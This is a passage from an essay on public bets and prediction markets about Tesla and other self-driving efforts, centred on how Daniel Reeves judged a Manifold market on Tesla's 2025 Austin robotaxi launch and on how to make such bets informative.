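On New Year's Eve 2020, comma.ai, a driver-assistance company founded by the hacker George Hotz, offered to bet Musk $10,000 that Tesla would not reach Level 5 in 2021. The company thought Tesla would get there, "but not that fast". Musk replied that Full Self-Driving would be much safer than the average driver that year, but that he couldn't speak for regulators. Comma.ai agreed to bet on his safety claim instead and proposed a test, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Autopilot vs Openpilot* (2021). Someone, apparently Hotz, would supervise a Model 3 as it drove him around for a month in January 2022. Musk would win if the car needed no help, and comma.ai would win if the driver had to intervene for safety or to reach a destination.

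Musk had not answered the second proposal when Tesla North reported it, so no bet had been agreed. His silence is weak evidence of doubt, because $10,000 was a trivial sum to him and he had little to gain from a contest with a small rival.

Within about two days, the subject had moved from Level 5 to above-average safety, and then to driving for a month without help. A month is far too short to test either of the earlier claims. A car that would crash on average once every 5,000 miles without a supervisor would have an 82 per cent chance of covering 1,000 miles in the month without crashing. Yet its crash rate would be more than 60 times American drivers' rate of police-reported crashes. A very safe car could also lose Musk the bet if it got stuck in a car park and needed help.

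In October 2024, after Tesla unveiled the Cybercab, the YouTube technology reviewer Marques Brownlee promised to shave his head on camera if Tesla sold one to a customer for $30,000 before 2027. Musk predicted that it was "gonna happen" but risked nothing. By the formula, Brownlee's bet made sense only if he was certain that Tesla would fail, because he had something to lose and nothing to win. He presumably gained attention, which the formula leaves out.

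Carscoops' *Tesla May Be About To Lose A Bet* reported that Tesla had sold no Cybercabs to customers by September 2026, and that Brownlee planned to donate to cancer research in January whatever happened. In early December Musk said that private sales would be slow, so Brownlee probably won't have to shave his head. A sale is easy to verify, but it would show little about how well the car drives, since selling a Cybercab that only works in Tesla's service areas would satisfy the bet. People could also argue about the price, because Tesla plans to charge separately for the software.

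Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, has a bet with the forecaster Nathan Young about the progress of Waymo's and Tesla's robotaxis. *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Nathan Young* (2025) opened in June 2025 on Metaculus, a site where people publish probabilities instead of betting. In an early forecast, eight people put the chance of a Marcus win at 66 per cent, a Young win at 27 per cent and "other" at 8 per cent. Including "other" is useful because it separates the risk of an unclear result from each man's chance of winning. The question closes on 31 December 2026, and Metaculus plans to resolve it on 1 March 2027.

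The entry with the longest deadline comes from Long Bets, a site for long-term public wagers, and Metaculus turned it into a forecasting question. The question is whether, by 1 January 2037, Tesla will have been the first company with a million Level 4 vehicles able to drive on over 90 per cent of public roads in the contiguous United States. The forecast in 2025 was 60 per cent. That implies at least a 60 per cent chance that some company will reach the goal by then, because Tesla cannot be first without reaching it. A no would be harder to interpret, since it could mean that the technology had failed or that Waymo had reached the goal first.

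### The dispute over Tesla's 2025 launch

Manifold traders spent months arguing about what the terms meant in a question on whether Tesla launched Level 4 robotaxis in summer 2025, even though the terms were unusually detailed. Daniel Reeves, who helped create the question and is also its judge, was not neutral. In April 2025, he had predicted in *We Regret To Inform You There Will Be No Tesla Robotaxis*, an issue of his newsletter AGI Friday, that there would be no Level 4 launch in Austin by the end of August. He promised traders that he would explain his reasoning openly.

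The bet's terms required a service that people could join without Tesla selecting them and that would take them anywhere in a reasonably large area. The bet would resolve as no if the car had a backup driver in the driver's seat or was driven remotely. Tesla then left the driver's seat empty and put an employee in the passenger seat, an arrangement the terms did not cover.

In early July 2025, Manifold's market *Will Tesla launch level 4 robotaxis this summer?* (2025), as it was then titled, stood at 50 per cent. Both sides argued from the SAE standard. A trader betting on yes argued that the taxis had to be above Level 3, because a Level 3 system needs a person to take over when prompted, and nobody could do that from the passenger seat, where Tesla's monitors sat. Since SAE has no fractional levels, that meant Level 4. Reeves answered that the same reasoning could put the taxis at Level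 2, because a Level 3 system lets the person look away from the road, and Tesla's monitors perhaps could not.

The SAE level depends on the design, not on where the employee sits, so neither argument works by itself. The taxis were Level 2 if Tesla's design relied on the monitor to catch mistakes, but they could have been Level 4 if the monitor was an extra precaution during early service.

Reeves adopted a rule along these lines. The launch did not count if the monitor had to watch the road the whole time with a finger on an emergency brake, even if the monitor never used it. His example was a car that would run over a child who darted into the road. Such a car needs a monitor whether or not a child appears. Later, on Manifold, he distinguished two kinds of stop button. A button that brakes at once to prevent a crash suggests supervision, but one that signals the car to stop when it safely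 can is compatible with Level 4.

The rule was sensible, but the traders lacked the facts needed to apply it, which Tesla had. They knew of one alarming case, described in Hetzner (2025), *‘Elon is gambling’*, in which a monitor had to step in as a taxi drove towards an oncoming train. Reeves doubted that a monitor using a touchscreen could react fast enough to prevent the worst crashes, and thought the monitors might be there mainly to help cars that got stuck. Another trader replied that slowing down is the right response to almost every danger. He added that Tesla moved monitors to the driver's seat for motorway trips, where they have to react faster, which suggested that they were there for safety.

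Crash reports didn't settle it either. Reeves found in AGI Friday's *Tesla Robotaxis vs Human Drivers (and Waymos and Zooxes)* that Tesla had reported nine crashes by mid-December 2025 but redacted the descriptions. He first estimated that the taxis had driven between 136,000 and 456,000 miles, so they might have crashed anywhere from once every 15,000 miles to once every 51,000. He dropped the lower mileage estimate after a trader on the other side of the bet persuaded him that he had misread a Tesla chart.

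Because there was so little direct evidence, Reeves added tests that relied on hindsight. The answer would be no if monitors were still present a year later, and presumably also if Tesla had not been open about remote operation and interventions by 22 June 2026. He proposed that the distance driven with an empty driver's seat should grow roughly exponentially over the year. In November 2025, Musk said unsupervised driving might be a few months away, which Reeves took as a sign that Tesla had not had it in August.

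The price fell to 19 per cent after Tesla launched in the Bay Area with a person in the driver's seat, according to AGI Friday's *Zuckerberg's Meta Confusion*. On Manifold, it was 4 per cent in October 2025 and 13 per cent later that month, although the number of traders had risen only from 231 to 232. The increase probably came from one or two trades, so it is weak evidence of any news about Tesla.

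Tesla's first rides without monitors, in January 2026, did not persuade Reeves. In AGI Friday's *Is Tesla Still Faking It?*, he noted that only five such pick-ups were known and that they might be another demonstration. By May he had read Tesla's full crash descriptions and its letter to Senator Markey, in which Tesla said that nobody monitored the taxis remotely in real time, though a remote operator could drive a stopped taxi at up to 10 miles per hour. In AGI Friday's *Teslapologetics* (2026), Reeves wrote that he was surprised by how favourable the facts were to Tesla, and that he now considered its latest software to be effectively between Level 3 and Level 4 in good conditions.

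In July he wrote in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that the monitors could not have prevented crashes at driving speeds, though they might have prevented scrapes while parking. He had just discovered Tesla's weakness at parking when his own car reversed into a concrete pillar. If he is right about the monitors, the best argument for a no is weaker than it seemed in 2025.

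Tesla failed the growth test. In June 2026, a Barclays analyst reported that Tesla had removed the monitors within its Austin service area but that the fleet had shrunk, according to Benzinga's *This Week In Tesla*. EVwire reported that by July Tesla had certified its own system as Level 4 in Texas. Reeves had agreed to trust a government's certification but not Tesla's word, and self-certification is closer to Tesla's word. The certification also came almost a year too late to show what the cars could do in August 2025.

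The question was still open in April 2026, at 11 per cent on Manifold, and Reeves expected "an easy NO" if nothing changed by June. His rules point to a no, given the shrinking fleet. But a no would not show that the taxis were below Level 4 in summer 2025. They may have been Level 4 all along, with monitors they did not need, and Tesla may have been slow to expand the service. In the formula, Reeves's tests made *a* low, because Tesla could have had the technology and still not produced the evidence he required.

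### The value and limits of public betting

A bet forces people to state precisely what they disagree about. No one could score Musk's confidence about Level 5 until comma.ai proposed a car, a month and a rule for interventions. Traders on the Manifold question also did useful research to support their bets, finding the relevant clauses of the SAE standard, correcting each other's mileage estimates and working out what Texas required of driverless fleets.

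Bets also make forecasters accountable, because a dated bet is hard to reinterpret. Reeves published a timeline of his own predictions about Tesla and told readers to treat one later amendment as an excuse. Accountability doesn't require money, though. Brooks has kept a similar public record since 2018 without staking any, and it has exposed his mistakes as well as the industry's. A stake mainly helps with people who would otherwise stop mentioning an embarrassing forecast.

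Most of the stakes may be too small to make anyone careful. Manifold uses play money, and the $10,000 bet between Carmack and Atwood is small compared with the billions that companies have invested in self-driving. Both men would be embarrassed to lose a famous bet through carelessness, which partly makes up for the small stakes. Larger stakes wouldn't fix bad wording, though. Polymarket's traders put millions of dollars on the Austin launch, and the final price mostly reflected their views on whether invited passengers counted as the public.

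People who volunteer to bet also tend to be unusually confident, interested in the subject and fond of betting, so a bet between two of them reveals little about what most engineers think. A prediction market partly corrects this by letting anyone trade against a price they think is wrong. But the correction is weak when few people trade or when many of the traders are fans or critics of the same company.

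Even large markets may not forecast much better than simpler methods. Reeves described a study he co-authored, *Prediction Without Markets*, which compared markets with polls and basic statistical models for American football, baseball and film revenues. The markets did only slightly better. Those subjects have plenty of past results to build a model from, whereas no company has launched a Level 5 car. Without past results, traders have more room to add information but less evidence to correct their errors.

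The most serious problem is that bettors replace the question they care about with one they can settle. Brownlee doubted driverless cars, but his bet depended on a sale, and comma.ai's offer used a month of driving to judge safety. Careful bettors can reduce this problem by choosing a test that cars would probably pass if they had the technology and fail if they didn't, which means keeping *a* high and *b* low.

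### What would make a bet informative

A public bet first needs measurable terms. A Manifold question on Tesla's ride-hailing service required 10,000 rides in 2025 with no human available as a backup. A forum post, *Predictions in mobility technology*, predicted that by 21 June 2026 Tesla would not have 50 taxis carrying paying members of the public in Austin, with no employee aboard, across at least 35 square miles. The follow-up, *Autonomous vehicle predictions 2026*, concluded that the prediction was right because a count of number plates had levelled off at 28. A count made by outsiders can miss cars, but people can use evidence to argue about it.

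Level 5 is harder to measure, but a bet could compare the car with a human driver. A judge might choose 100 trips at random across the country and throughout the year, and have a competent driver attempt each one on the same day as the car. The car would have to complete every trip that the driver completed, without remote help. The bettors would not have to define an emergency to account for snow and floods, because the driver's result would show what was reasonable that day.

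Bettors should name the judge in advance, and the judge should have no stake in the outcome. Reeves was open about his views and published his arguments, so traders could challenge him. Grugett's position was more awkward because he placed an order for 150,000 units of play money on Tesla in the question he would resolve. One trader said the only risk in betting against him was whether he would judge honestly.

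Bets on several dates would reveal more than a bet on a single deadline, especially at odds other than even. Suppose someone makes three separate bets on Level 5, again with invented numbers.

| Level 5 by | Bettor risks | To win | Implied probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | $1,000 | $19,000 | 5% |
| January 2030 | $1,000 | $4,000 | 20% |
| January 2035 | $1,000 | $1,000 | 50% |

Accepting all three bets would show that the bettor thinks Level 5 is more likely than not by 2035 and has a reasonable chance of arriving by 2030. If the bettor also refused an even bet on 2030, that would put their probability for that date between 20 and 50 per cent. Carmack and Atwood could still each publish the odds at which he would take either side today. Readers would then learn how far apart the two men are now, more than four years after they bet at even odds.
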